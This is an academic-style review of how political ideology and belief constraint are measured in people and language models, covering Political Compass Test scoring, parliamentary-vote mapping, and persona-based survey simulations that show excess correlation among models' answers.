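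Part of the reason is that politicians' opinions really are more constrained than the public's. Parties may account for much of the rest. *Polarization and Ideology* (Aldrich and Sparks, 2014) simulated legislatures, varying the number of dimensions in members' preferences, and found that party polarisation could make estimates of that number misleading. For example, a chamber might have two parties of equal size, one averaging −2 on each of two issues and the other averaging +2. Within each party, members' positions on the two issues are unrelated and have a standard deviation of 1. The correlation between the issues across the whole chamber is then 0.8, so a single dimension would predict most votes, even though only party membership connects the two issues.

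Pooling votes across bills has a similar effect. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* reports that the one-dimensional pattern in whole Congresses often disappears within individual bills, and that voting on most major bills has several dimensions. NOMINATE's accuracy therefore doesn't show that legislators derive their votes from a single principle.

### What a middling score can hide

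Scores are harder to interpret for voters, who mix positions more freely. For example, three people might choose among policies on a seven-point scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

| | Health | Immigration | Taxes | Abortion | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 1 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| Daniel | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Ruth | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Priya and Daniel disagree about everything but have the same average. If the survey allows only a liberal or a conservative answer to each question, Ruth gets the most conservative score possible and Priya scores in the middle, even though all of Priya's views are further from the centre than any of Ruth's.

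Broockman (2015), in *Approaches to Studying Policy Representation*, argued that ideological scores of this sort measure how consistently people take one side, not how moderate their views are. He wrote seven concrete policies for each of 12 issues, with the third and fifth matching the usual positions of the two American parties. On the typical issue, about 45% of the public chose a policy more extreme than either party's position, and 18% chose the middle policy. People who scored near the middle of a standard ideological scale were no more likely than others to support moderate policies.

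He also surveyed 515 people twice. Answers to the same question correlated at 0.56 over time, while answers to different questions correlated at only 0.13. If noise were the main reason the second figure is low, it should have lowered the first too. Dividing 0.13 by 0.56 roughly corrects for noise but still gives only 0.23. Many people seem to have lasting views on particular issues that their ideology doesn't predict.

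Overlooking this can reverse a judgement about how well a representative reflects her voters. Suppose five voters each hold liberal views on three of five issues and conservative views on the other two, and every issue has a liberal majority. A representative who follows the majority on each issue casts five liberal votes, so her score is more liberal than that of any voter in the district. To match their scores, she would have to vote against the majority on two issues.

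In 2023 Anthony Fowler and colleagues concluded that one dimension summarises the views of about three-quarters of American voters well, and that many of those voters are genuine centrists. Broockman and Lauderdale (2025), in *Moderates*, tried the same method on simulated voters. Among those whose opinions in 15 areas were completely unrelated, it classified 75% as ideological. The method allowed ideological voters any position along a line but gave non-ideological voters a single shared pattern, so most voters who fitted neither description were closer to the line and were classified as ideological.

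Broockman and Lauderdale recommend asking people the same questions several times. A researcher can then split an answer into three parts, y = β(x − α) + ν + ε, where β(x − α) is what the person's ideology predicts, ν is a lasting departure from that ideology on one issue, and ε is whatever changes from one interview to the next. A single interview can't separate ν from ε, so a conservative who firmly supports abortion rights looks the same as one who ticked the wrong box. In an earlier analysis, Lauderdale and other colleagues attributed only about 25% of the stable variation in opinion to liberal-conservative ideology.

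### Ways to measure structure

Researchers usually start describing how survey answers relate to each other with a correlation matrix, a table showing the correlation between every pair of questions. For *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, Ma and Powell (2025) asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements, which makes 2,016 pairs. The correlations ranged from −0.65 to 0.76. Wanting the government to prioritise climate change correlated at 0.58 with thinking that more guns are bad for society, although neither view implies the other.

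Principal component analysis condenses such a matrix. Its first component is the weighted sum of the answers that captures as much of the variation among people as possible, and this component's share of the total variance is a common measure of how one-dimensional the answers are. For example, if support for a wealth tax, a higher minimum wage and free school meals have the same positive correlation r between every pair, the first component's share is (1 + 2r)/3. That is 73% when r is 0.6 and 47% when r is 0.2.

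A common factor that explains 47% of the variance in three items is weaker than it may sound, because three unrelated items would already give 33%. The share also falls as the questionnaire gets longer. If all items correlate at 0.2, three items give 47% and ten give 28%, so it is misleading to compare percentages from questionnaires of different lengths.

Very different patterns of correlation can give the first component similar shares of the variance. If party loyalty correlates at 0.6 with views on both guns and climate, and those views correlate at 0.36 with each other, the first component takes 68% of the variance. If all three items correlate at 0.6, it takes 73%. Partial correlations, which measure how strongly two answers correlate after accounting for the others, distinguish the two cases. In the first case, the partial correlation between guns and climate is zero, because party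 loyalty explains the whole connection. In the second case, each partial correlation is 0.375.

A belief network turns such numbers into a graph, with items as nodes and correlations or partial correlations as edges. Centrality measures how important a node is, for instance by adding up the strength of its edges or counting how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. Party loyalty is the most central node in the example. If the survey had left it out, the graph would have shown a direct edge of 0.36 between guns and climate, with no sign that party loyalty connected them.

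### What belief networks have found

Andrei Boutyline and Stephen Vaisey tested a theory about what organises American political opinion in 2017, using a belief network. The linguist George Lakoff had proposed that people apply their ideal of the family to politics, with conservatives favouring a strict father and liberals favouring nurturing parents. If he was right, attitudes to child-rearing should be near the centre of the network. Boutyline and Vaisey built the network from correlations in the American National Election Study of 2000, and found that people's identification of themselves as liberal or conservative was at the centre instead. They also compared 44 demographic groups, and found that the groups differed in how strongly their beliefs were correlated but not in what organised those beliefs.

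Mark Brandt, Chris Sibley and Danny Osborne reported something similar in 2019 from a large national survey in New Zealand. Symbolic attachments, such as support for a party or a political label, were more central than positions on policy. These findings recall Converse's Socialist, who was sure of the label but vague about the doctrine. But correlations can't show whether people adopt policies to suit a label or choose the label that suits their policies. A central node also isn't necessarily a core concept in Freeden's sense, because identifying as a conservative may predict many of a person's answers without giving any of them its meaning.

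### A pattern across people and a pattern in one mind

A network drawn from a survey describes differences between people and need not match how any one person's beliefs are connected. Suppose half the residents of the town that votes on Sunday closing think like Elias, and the more they favour closing, the more they favour a higher minimum wage. The other half think like Margaret, and the more they favour closing, the more suspicious they are of wage laws. Across the whole town, the two patterns could cancel out and leave a correlation of zero, even though each half clearly connects the issues.

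Amir Goldberg introduced relational class analysis, a method for finding groups like these, in a 2011 study of musical taste. The method compares respondents in pairs, looking at the gaps between each person's answers to different questions. Two people who are both much keener on Sunday closing than on the minimum wage connect the issues in a similar way. So do two people whose answers are mirror images, because they agree about which positions belong together and differ only about which side to take. An algorithm then sorts respondents into groups with similar patterns.

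In 2014 Delia Baldassarri and Goldberg applied the method to American election surveys from 1984 to 2004 and found three groups. Ideologues organised their views along the usual liberal-conservative line. Alternatives combined liberal economic views with conservative moral ones, or the reverse. Agnostics' views were only weakly connected. Boutyline and Vaisey, who also searched their data for groups that organise beliefs differently, disagree. They concluded that Americans' beliefs are organised by the same principle, though to different degrees.

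Relational class analysis still infers how people think from one set of answers per person. A more direct test is to change one of a person's beliefs and see whether related beliefs change too, as Converse's dynamic version of constraint predicts. Coppock and Green (2022) found no dynamic constraint even in a sample of elites, whose opinions do correlate in an ordinary survey. Beliefs may take longer to adjust than an experiment lasts. Coppock and Green suggest that other people may be more likely to chide elites for inconsistent positions, and they offer some experimental evidence for this. If so, social pressure might contribute as much as reasoning to the strong correlations among politically expert people.

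### Networks with several kinds of concept

Many belief networks treat all their nodes alike, but Joseph, Williams and Lazer (2026), in *A conceptual framework for ideology in online discourse*, distinguish four kinds. Values, such as collective liberation, are the most abstract. Attitudes are evaluations, such as support for affirmative action. Beliefs are judgements about what is true, such as that the police disproportionately target people of colour, and rationalisations are reasons that justify a belief. Links run within each kind and between neighbouring levels, from values to attitudes to beliefs to rationalisations. A network counts as an ideology only if it concerns a particular domain of social life, keeps a stable core over time and belongs to some groups but not to everybody. Its concepts must also be more closely connected to one another than to outside concepts, and they must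 not contradict one another.

To show how this could work, Joseph and colleagues analysed 62,045 tweets about race that 607 users sent between 2012 and 2022. They listed 112 concepts from three racial ideologies and used a language model to mark which ones each tweet expressed. They then used a statistical model to find concepts that the same users tended to express within the same year. They labelled three known adherents of each ideology for this second model, but didn't specify which concepts belonged to which ideology.

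The best version recovered two ideologies. Colour-blindness is broadly the view that the United States has moved beyond race, and intersectionality is the view that identity is many-sided and that inequality comes mainly from structural conditions. The three most characteristic concepts of intersectionality were all values, while those of colour-blindness were an attitude and two beliefs. Yet values were more densely linked in colour-blindness, with 32% of the possible links against about 5% in intersectionality, and beliefs were more densely linked in intersectionality, with 32% against 11% in colour-blindness. A concept can therefore be characteristic of an ideology without being well connected to the ideology's other concepts.

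Joseph and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a robust finding about race. Some of the labels were wrong. For example, the language model labelled an intersectional advocate's tweet, "Race is not real. Anti-Black racism is real", as expressing the colour-blind belief that race is a superficial trait. The statistical model estimated a near-zero chance that the advocate would express that belief, so a map of the structure can help researchers find mistakes in the evidence behind it. There were also almost no links to rationalisations, which people seldom express in tweets, and this is a serious gap in an account of why beliefs go together.

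The framework keeps much of Freeden's theory. It describes an ideology by its concepts and their relations, an ideology's core should outlast changes around it, and different ideologies can share concepts. The framework can also be tested, because the data can fail to support the analyst's categories. When the researchers added white supremacy as a third ideology, no version of the model fitted all three well. They had expected this because such content is rare on Twitter.

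The main loss is decontestation, the way an ideology fixes the meaning of a contested concept. The item "Justice as the redress of structural inequality" already assumes one meaning of justice. The model can estimate who expresses that idea, but it can't show that two groups mean different things by justice unless the researchers had already noticed the difference and written an item for each meaning. Its links between concepts are also weaker than Freeden's. They show that users expressed two concepts together more often than chance would predict, but not that one concept gives the other its meaning.

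The model also puts associations that all users share in a background layer, because Joseph and colleagues hold that a belief everyone shares isn't ideological. For Freeden, ideologies compete to get everyone to take their meanings for granted. If an ideology succeeded completely, the model would therefore treat its associations as background rather than as ideology.

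## Questionnaires and votes used to place models on a political map

The Political Compass Test (PCT), a free online questionnaire, is one of the most popular tools for measuring a language model's politics. It appeared in 2001 and seems to have changed little since. It places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian.

### How 62 answers become two coordinates

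The PCT has 62 statements, such as "The rich are too highly taxed", "All authority should be questioned" and "Astrology accurately explains many things". Respondents can strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree, and there is no neutral option. Each answer is worth a fixed number of points on one axis. The coordinate on each axis is C = c + w₁(a₁) + w₂(a₂) + …, where c is a constant, a₁ is the answer to the first statement on that axis and w₁(a₁) is the number of points for that answer.

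The website doesn't publish the points, so Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues reconstructed them in *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026). They submitted 372 sets of random answers and fitted a formula to the coordinates they got back. On 50 sets they had left out of the fitting, the formula's typical error was about 0.003 on axes that run from −10 to +10.

In this reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one, and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one extreme to the other moves the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points or the social coordinate by an average of 0.47, so a single economic answer matters more than twice as much as a single social one. On each axis, these movements add up to about 20 points, the axis's full width. Random answers would give a standard deviation of about 2.0 points for economic scores and about 1.2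 for social scores.

To give the test to a model, a researcher turns each statement into a prompt by adding a question about the model's opinion, the four options and, usually, an instruction to choose one. Sending each statement in a separate conversation prevents earlier answers from influencing later ones. The researcher can score the model's reply, or look up the probability the model gave each option and calculate an average score weighted by those probabilities. The second approach keeps more information, since a model that gives "agree" a probability of 51% will often produce the same reply as one that gives it 99%.

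### The first results and an early critique

Jochen Hartmann and colleagues reported in January 2023 that ChatGPT was left-libertarian, and others, including Fabio Motoki and David Rozado, reached similar conclusions. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass Test (PCT) to a language model by February 2024. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5. Ten used prompts meant to force a choice, and only three checked robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. In one of those three, GPT-3.5 looked considerably more centrist when the researchers negated the statements.

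Röttger and colleagues then tested ten models. Without an instruction to choose, even the most compliant model failed to pick an option for about a quarter of the statements, and GPT-4 never picked one. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95% stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion, 63% gave arguments for both sides, and only 6% refused to answer. The researchers also added pressure, for example by telling the model that they would lose their job if it didn't choose. This had almost no effect on GPT-4 and made the Llama 2 models less compliant. A side that a model takes only under pressure is weak evidence about what it would tell an ordinary user.

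Small changes in the wording of the question also changed the scores. When Röttger and colleagues asked Mistral 7B for its "perspective" on the statements, it scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social one. When they asked how it "perceives" the statements, it scored −6.0 and −3.5. This gap was larger than the one between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Political Compass Test website's 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements across ten phrasings. Both models nevertheless stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every phrasing.

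### What moves the score

Later studies vary many features of the test at once and estimate how much each one matters. Debevc and colleagues tested eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They drew 300 test designs at a time from a much larger set of combinations of language, introduction, instruction, answer labels and option order, choosing them so that the alternatives for each feature appeared about equally often. Each of the 14 languages, for example, appeared about 21 times in each set of 300.

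The larger models were usually left-libertarian on average. Changing the language often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. The wording of the instruction and the answer format also had clear effects. Storing the model's parameters less precisely to save memory made little difference. Always choosing the most probable answer can make a model look more stable than it is, because a slight change in the prompt may then flip an answer completely instead of slightly shifting its probability.

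On a 20-point axis, a shift of half a point can change which of two models is further to the left. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave the PCT to five models, including GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large, in English, Spanish and French. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten possible pairs of models, though some of the reversals involved models with nearly equal scores. The general pattern held with a new translation of the questionnaire, but individual shifts changed size and sometimes direction. However, Levy Yeyati and colleagues cite research by Weeber and colleagues that used 239 statements from voting-advice websites and found very few differences among five western European languages.

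Further training can also change the score, even when the training text has nothing to do with politics. In *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test*, Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) trained copies of four small models on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four kinds of task, such as summarising and answering questions. They ran the PCT thousands of times and kept 2,693 complete results. Each type of text had 16 comparisons, one for each model and task. On the social axis, neutral text significantly changed the score in 15 comparisons and political text in 13. On the economic axis, each type changed it significantly in 11.

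If training on neutral text changes a model's score about as often as training on political text, a change in the score is poor evidence that the model has absorbed a political view. These counts don't show, however, that the two types of text had effects of the same size or in the same direction. Kamal and colleagues found similar results with another questionnaire, the 8 Values test. Settings that control how randomly a model picks its words hardly affected scores on either test.

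Such settings can also change results greatly on other surveys. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 questions from the World Values Survey to four small models and compared their answers with those of people in several countries. When a Mistral model explained its reasoning and chose its words partly at random, its typical distance from the average American answer was about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. When it reasoned but always chose the most probable word, the distance was about 0.43. By the same measure, the average answers in Germany and Iran, the most dissimilar pair of countries, were about 0.26 apart. Depending on how the model chose its words, a researcher could conclude that its values were close to American ones or far from those of any country. Even the version that matched Americans best on average differed from them in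 how its answers correlated with one another.

### Scores near the centre

A score near zero can mean that a model has moderate views or that its answers didn't depend on the statements. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options in half of their designs so that a bias toward the first option, for example, would cancel out. Without this precaution, a model that always picked the first option, "strongly disagree", would score about 0.0 on the economic axis and a distinctly authoritarian +4.4 on the social axis.

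Debevc and colleagues looked at individual answers to tell moderation from inattention. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, had a score near the centre, and exactly half of its answers pointed in a left or libertarian direction, as one would expect by chance. It also chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" for nearly four statements in five, far more often than one would expect of a moderate. In the largest Gemma model, 71% of the economic answers pointed left. When told to answer as a centrist, this model mostly gave milder answers and seldom changed sides. Its share of strong answers to economic statements fell from 61% to 21%, but 64% of the answers still pointed left.

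Strong opinions on different issues can also cancel out in an overall score, as they do for many voters. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked models 46 policy questions from an American survey with 60,000 respondents. The study has since been extended to models from 2026. Mistral Large was liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on policing. Across all models and issues, about half of the positions were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's.

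### The same model in different roles

A PCT score describes the persona that answered, and the same model can get a very different score with another persona. In tests by Debevc and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B had an economic score of −2.7 by default, +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.4 as a Marxist. A model whose score can change this much must be responding to the content of the statements and not just to their format.

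For *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) had seven models take the Political Compass Test as each of 200,000 invented personas, such as a French filmmaker and a Sri Lankan athletics coach. Software limited replies to the test's four options, so the models couldn't refuse. Most of the resulting scores were left-libertarian. The personas' positions covered 14% to 35% of the political map in the four smaller models, and 37% to 49% in the three larger ones. Historians tended to score further left than the average persona, and business people further right. Much of the difference came from a few statements, including one on whether land should be for sale.

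Bernardelle and colleagues then added a political label to every description. The label "a right leaning authoritarian" moved all seven models in the expected direction on both axes. The label "a left leaning libertarian" moved all of them towards the libertarian end, but three of the four smaller models also moved to the right on economics, one by 2.8 points. This shift may reflect the American use of "libertarian", which usually refers to supporters of free markets, rather than the PCT's use of the word as the opposite of authoritarian.

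### Votes on bills and motions

Researchers can use parliamentary votes instead of questions chosen by a website's creators. Aldahoul and colleagues asked models to pretend to be members of the US House of Representatives and vote on 1,221 bills and resolutions from 2007 onwards. They used a version of NOMINATE, the method that infers positions from patterns of agreement in votes, to place 42 models on the same map as 1,327 real legislators. On the main dimension, most models were between the two parties. On the second dimension, which roughly concerns civil rights, they were more liberal than most Democrats.

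The models' positions depended on which people the researchers compared them with. On 1,749 Supreme Court cases, every model was to the left of the moderately conservative justices John Roberts and Anthony Kennedy. On the survey questions, every model was on the Democratic side, and GPT-4o and several others were well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The models' order also differed between the congressional votes and the survey. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on the votes but among the most liberal on the survey, and Phi 3.5 MoE did the reverse.

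Aldahoul and colleagues point out that the description of a bill or court case rarely makes clear which side is the liberal one. On the court cases, a typical model agreed almost equally often with the usual position of justices appointed by each party. A model that sees only a short description of a bill also lacks information that legislators have, such as who sponsored it and what the party leaders want. Some of the models' apparent moderation on votes may therefore come from not knowing which side is liberal.

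In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) asked mostly small, older models to vote on 2,701 motions from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. They showed the models only the part of a Dutch or Norwegian motion that calls for action, because the preamble often contains persuasive language. To make a map, they fitted a formula that used each party's votes to predict how political scientists had rated it on economic and cultural scales. They then applied the formula to the models' votes.

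In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing and green parties and least with far-right parties. On the Dutch map, however, they fell near the middle of both scales, while the progressive parties they tended to vote with were much closer to the liberal end of the cultural scale. Noise may explain this, because a partly random voting record tends to fall near the middle of such a map. Agreement rates can also mislead, because a model that votes for almost everything will agree most with whichever parties support the most motions, whatever those motions propose.

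The models' votes also depended on which party appeared to have proposed the motion. Chen and colleagues presented each motion again, attributing it to each party. In all three countries, GPT-4o mini became less likely to support a motion attributed to a right-wing party. Llama 2 7B often became more supportive whichever party they named. A score based on anonymous motions may therefore not predict how a model votes on the same motions once a party's name is attached. Rewording the instruction sometimes changed individual votes, especially in smaller models, but the overall pattern remained.

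### Predicting behaviour elsewhere

Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether the models' political leanings also appear in ordinary use. They took the first political question from each of 1,019 real political conversations between people and GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and put it to five newer models. Three other models classified each reply as liberal, conservative or neutral. The table covers the 883 conversations for which all three gave a usable classification. The last column is the percentage of liberal replies minus the percentage of conservative ones.

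| Model | Conservative | Neutral | Liberal | Net liberal lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 6.5% | 80.8% | 12.8% | +6.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.4% | 66.2% | 20.4% | +7.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | +12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8% | 79.6% | 17.6% | +14.8 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.9% | 76.2% | 20.9% | +18.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 6.0% | 64.4% | 29.6% | +23.5 |

In conversation, all the models leaned in the direction their survey answers suggested, but most of their replies were neutral. A model that sides with strong Democrats when it has to choose may just explain the issue in conversation. The survey was less reliable for predicting how models differed from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, was among the most conservative models on the survey but in the middle of the group in conversation. Aldahoul and colleagues say the two measures agree in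 overall direction but not issue by issue. The three judges often disagreed, and each came from a company whose models were being judged, so small differences in the table may not mean much.

In a separate experiment, Aldahoul and colleagues tested whether a model's position on an issue predicts its effect on users. They had 1,523 Americans discuss policies such as gun control for three minutes with models that had scored as liberal or conservative on that issue. Participants moved towards the model's side when the model had instructions to argue for it. When the models had no such instructions, the researchers found no effect, and their estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect they had decided in advance to count as meaningful.

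Debevc and colleagues tested whether giving a model a political persona changes how it does two routine tasks. Personas could move a model several points on the PCT, but they had only a modest effect on how likely it was to classify a text as hate speech. On a small test of 30 debate topics, most political personas made models about 10 percentage points less accurate at recognising whether a topic was phrased positively or negatively towards its target. The researchers left for later work the question of whether PCT scores themselves correlate with performance on such tasks.

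The other studies offer less evidence on this point. Kamal and colleagues, Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Libovický, and Bernardelle and colleagues compared questionnaire answers with other questionnaire answers, and Chen and colleagues compared votes with votes. Röttger and colleagues, however, let models write freely about the Political Compass Test statements and found that the models' positions changed again.

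### Meanings that the scoring takes for granted

Freeden's theory suggests a different objection, which would apply even if the score were perfectly stable. To score an answer about freedom or authority, the scorer must assume one meaning of the word.

A respondent's answer to the PCT statement "The freer the market, the freer the people" doesn't show which kind of freedom they have in mind. Agreeing moves the economic score to the right, which makes sense if a free market is one without government restrictions. Nora understood liberty as control over one's own property, so she would agree. Elias understood it as independence from employers, so he would probably disagree. But he could also take a free market to be one that no company dominates, so that workers can leave a bad job and small shops can compete. He would then agree because he wants stricter laws against monopolies, and his score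 would still move to the right. Margaret might disagree because she thinks unrestrained trade destroys the customs on which a community's freedom depends.

If Elias agreed with the PCT's statement that a "genuine free market" requires restrictions on companies that create monopolies, his answer about free markets and free people would be much easier to interpret. But this is the only statement that affects neither coordinate. Debevc and colleagues checked on the website that the result is the same whichever answer one gives.

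Giving the statement some points would not solve the problem, because the score is a sum in which each answer has a fixed value. Agreeing that freer markets make freer people earns the same points whatever the respondent thinks about monopolies. If Freeden is right that concepts get their meaning from neighbouring concepts, the value of one answer would have to depend on the others, which fixed points don't allow.

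The statement "All authority should be questioned" is similarly ambiguous. A model's agreement might reflect suspicion of authority, based on the view that nobody has a right to command others without their consent. It might also reflect support for strengthening authority, based on the view that authority is more secure when officials explain their decisions and courts hear appeals. A better way to distinguish these positions would be to ask whether people should obey an official who has listened to their objections but failed to persuade them.

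The scoring also assumes that certain positions belong together. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as left-wing authoritarians, about 74% of the economic answers were left-wing, excluding the smallest model, but only 48% of the social answers were authoritarian. In this role, Gemma 3 27B rejected a statement about racial superiority by appealing to socialist equality and class solidarity. The PCT scores that answer as libertarian. The model may have failed to play the part, but a believer in one-party socialist rule could give the same answer for the same reason. Debevc and colleagues mention several possible explanations, including a mismatch between the PCT's categories and the models' own associations, gaps in the training data, and the effects of safety training.

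This objection shows that a score can't reveal what "freedom" means in a model's answers, but not that the meaning differs between models. If "free market" meant an unregulated market in every model's answers, the ambiguity would do little harm to comparisons between models.

### The case for using scores

Scores are easy to produce and compare. A single PCT takes 62 short prompts, and software can run hundreds of versions without anyone reading the answers. Averaging the scores removes much of the instability that Röttger and colleagues found. Suppose that one run of the test has a standard deviation of 2 points, about as much as random answering produces on the economic axis. The average of n independent runs then has a standard deviation of 2/√n, which is 0.12 points for 300 runs. Averaging can't correct errors that every run shares, such as those from a rule that scores Elias's answers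 wrongly, but it does estimate fairly precisely where a model lands under a stated range of conditions.

The PCT, American survey questions, Supreme Court cases, European motions and real conversations all place most of the capable models they cover left of centre. These methods have different weaknesses, so a single flaw is unlikely to explain why their results lean the same way.

Scores are particularly useful for comparing versions of one model under the same conditions. Aldahoul and colleagues gave their survey questions to the base and post-trained versions of three models. On their scale, the average strong Democrat in the 2022 survey was at −3.1 and the average strong Republican at about +4.2. Two of the base models were near the centre and the third was moderately liberal, while all three post-trained versions were close to the average strong Democrat. Post-training moved Qwen 2.5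 7B 3.4 points toward the liberal end, Falcon 3 2.9 points and Llama 3.1 70B 1.0 point. The base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers, so post-training seems to have made the answers more consistent as well as more liberal.

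## Correlations among a model's answers compared with those of people

A questionnaire score adds up a model's answers but doesn't show how they relate to one another. Survey researchers study this in people as constraint, meaning how well one belief predicts another, and usually measure it with correlations. These correlations require many respondents, and a language model is only one. Researchers therefore tend to describe hundreds of people to a model, have it answer a survey as each of them, and compare the results with those from a survey of real people.

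### Too much constraint

Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compared correlations among the answers of 28 models with those among people's answers. They gave the models personas with demographic traits and used 52 attitude questions from the 2024 General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults. They calculated polychoric correlations, which suit questions with a few ordered options. The method assumes that a continuous opinion lies behind each answer and estimates how strongly those opinions correlate.

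They measured constraint by the first principal component's share of the variance and by effective dependence, which is based on the determinant of the correlation matrix. The determinant is 1 when no answers correlate and 0 when at least one answer is an exact linear function of the others. A common version of the index is D = 1 − |R|^(1/p), where |R| is the determinant and p is the number of questions. It runs from 0 (no linear dependence) to 1 (complete dependence).

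The first component's share of the variance and effective dependence can disagree. Suppose a survey has two questions on taxes and two on abortion. In one population, every pair of answers correlates at 0.3. In another, the two tax answers correlate at 0.9, as do the two abortion answers, but answers on taxes are uncorrelated with answers on abortion. The first component's share is 47.5% in both populations. Effective dependence is 0.10 in the first and 0.56 in the second, where one tax answer closely predicts the other.

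Barrie and Cerina found substantially more constraint among the models' personas than among people. The models' answers also put too much weight on the leading dimension of the human answers and lacked their secondary structure. Secondary dimensions allow for someone like Priya, who has a mix of very liberal and very conservative views. A simulated public without these dimensions would contain too few such people.

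Accounting for the personas' traits reduced constraint far more in the models than in people. The models' answers were therefore closer than people's to the case in which only party loyalty connected views on guns and climate.

How researchers ask the questions can produce part of this result. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026) point out in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* that most earlier studies asked each question separately. Only the persona's description can then connect one answer to another. Among personas with identical descriptions, any remaining correlation is due to chance, whatever the model has learned about people.

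### Party lines and added noise

Newer models show the same excess. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to American surveys. Compared with the human samples, the models' answers on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation. GPT-6.1-Sol, the most capable of the three, was the most extreme, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, which could have made its answers more consistent.

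Part of the gap could come from people answering carelessly, since random errors weaken correlations, but this doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Bang and colleagues adjusted the answers of one model, Qwen3.8-27B, to match the real distribution within each party. Its personas were then only about half as consistent as people when asked the same question twice, yet their answers on unrelated issues were still about 1.2 times as strongly correlated as people's.

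Adding randomness can bring the correlations down to the human level, but it does so by making the model's answers less consistent than people's. Bang and colleagues tried more random word choice, longer life stories and instructions to avoid following a party line. With these changes, Qwen's personas switched sides on an issue in 15% to 18% of repeated answers, compared with 8% for real respondents over ten days. When the researchers made the personas answer more consistently, most of the excess correlation returned.

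A better remedy was to give each persona some lasting disagreements with its party, for instance by stating that its views on climate were somewhat more liberal than those of people with similar politics. Personas who followed politics less closely got more of these disagreements. Qwen's correlations across issues then came within about 10% of the human level, and its consistency nearly matched that of people. The models could use the missing differences between people once the researchers supplied them, but did not produce them on their own.

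Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, found a similar lack of variety in models' answers when simulating Europeans. They described 14,000 European Social Survey respondents from 28 countries to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, then compared the models' answers to 15 questions with the respondents' own. They measured variety with the participation ratio, (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the variance that one principal component captures. The ratio would be 15 if the answers were all unrelated and 1 if they all moved together. It was 9.7 for people, 5.0 for Gemini and 5.3 for GPT-5-mini. Random errors raise the human figure somewhat, so the true gap is probably smaller.

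Models can also show too little constraint. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated Singaporeans' attitudes to immigration were less closely connected than those of real Singaporeans. The average shortfall was 0.12 or 0.17 on a scale of association from 0 to 1, depending on the sampling method. The simulated moral attitudes were slightly too closely connected, by 0.02 or 0.06. A model may exaggerate familiar political divisions and miss connections that are specific to a country.

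A model could match the correlations among people's answers without matching their whole sets of answers. Kumagae and Kaneko compared sets of 100 answers by measuring how far each real respondent was from the nearest simulated one. In their main tests, all six models did worse than a program that drew each answer at random from the real distribution for that question. On an overall measure of correlations, this program scored about as well as one half of the human sample did against the other half, even though it drew each answer independently.

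### What counts as a population

Correlations can't be computed if a model gives the same answers every time, so a researcher has to vary something, and what they vary determines what a correlation means.

The simplest way to look for correlations is to ask one model the same questions repeatedly. Suppose its answers favor rent control in 80% of runs and a wealth tax in 60%. If each question has its own conversation, about 48% of paired runs will favor both, as chance predicts, and the correlation will be near zero even if the model would give the same argument for both policies. If both questions are in one conversation, a correlation can show that the first answer affects the second. This effect might reflect a connection between the policies or just a tendency to stay consistent with earlier text.

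A model's answers also vary little between repeated runs. Suchecki and Florès had GPT-5-mini answer three times as each of 1,000 personas. The variation between runs was 12% of the variation in real people's answers that the persona descriptions couldn't predict.

A second option is to vary the prompt, since small changes in wording can change a model's answers. The correlations then show which answers are affected by the same changes. For example, if one version of the instructions makes the model more agreeable, it may express more support for both a flat tax and a steeply progressive one. Support for the two policies would then correlate positively across many versions, although few people would consider supporting both a coherent view of taxation.

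Different models can also serve as the respondents. For *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) asked ten models questions on topics such as adoption, immigration and free speech. They averaged each model's answers on each topic, on a scale from −1 to 1, and correlated the averages across the models. Support for adoption rights correlated with support for surrogacy at about 0.91, and both correlated positively with support for women's rights and environmentalism. More surprisingly, support for immigration correlated positively with secularism and caution about AI.

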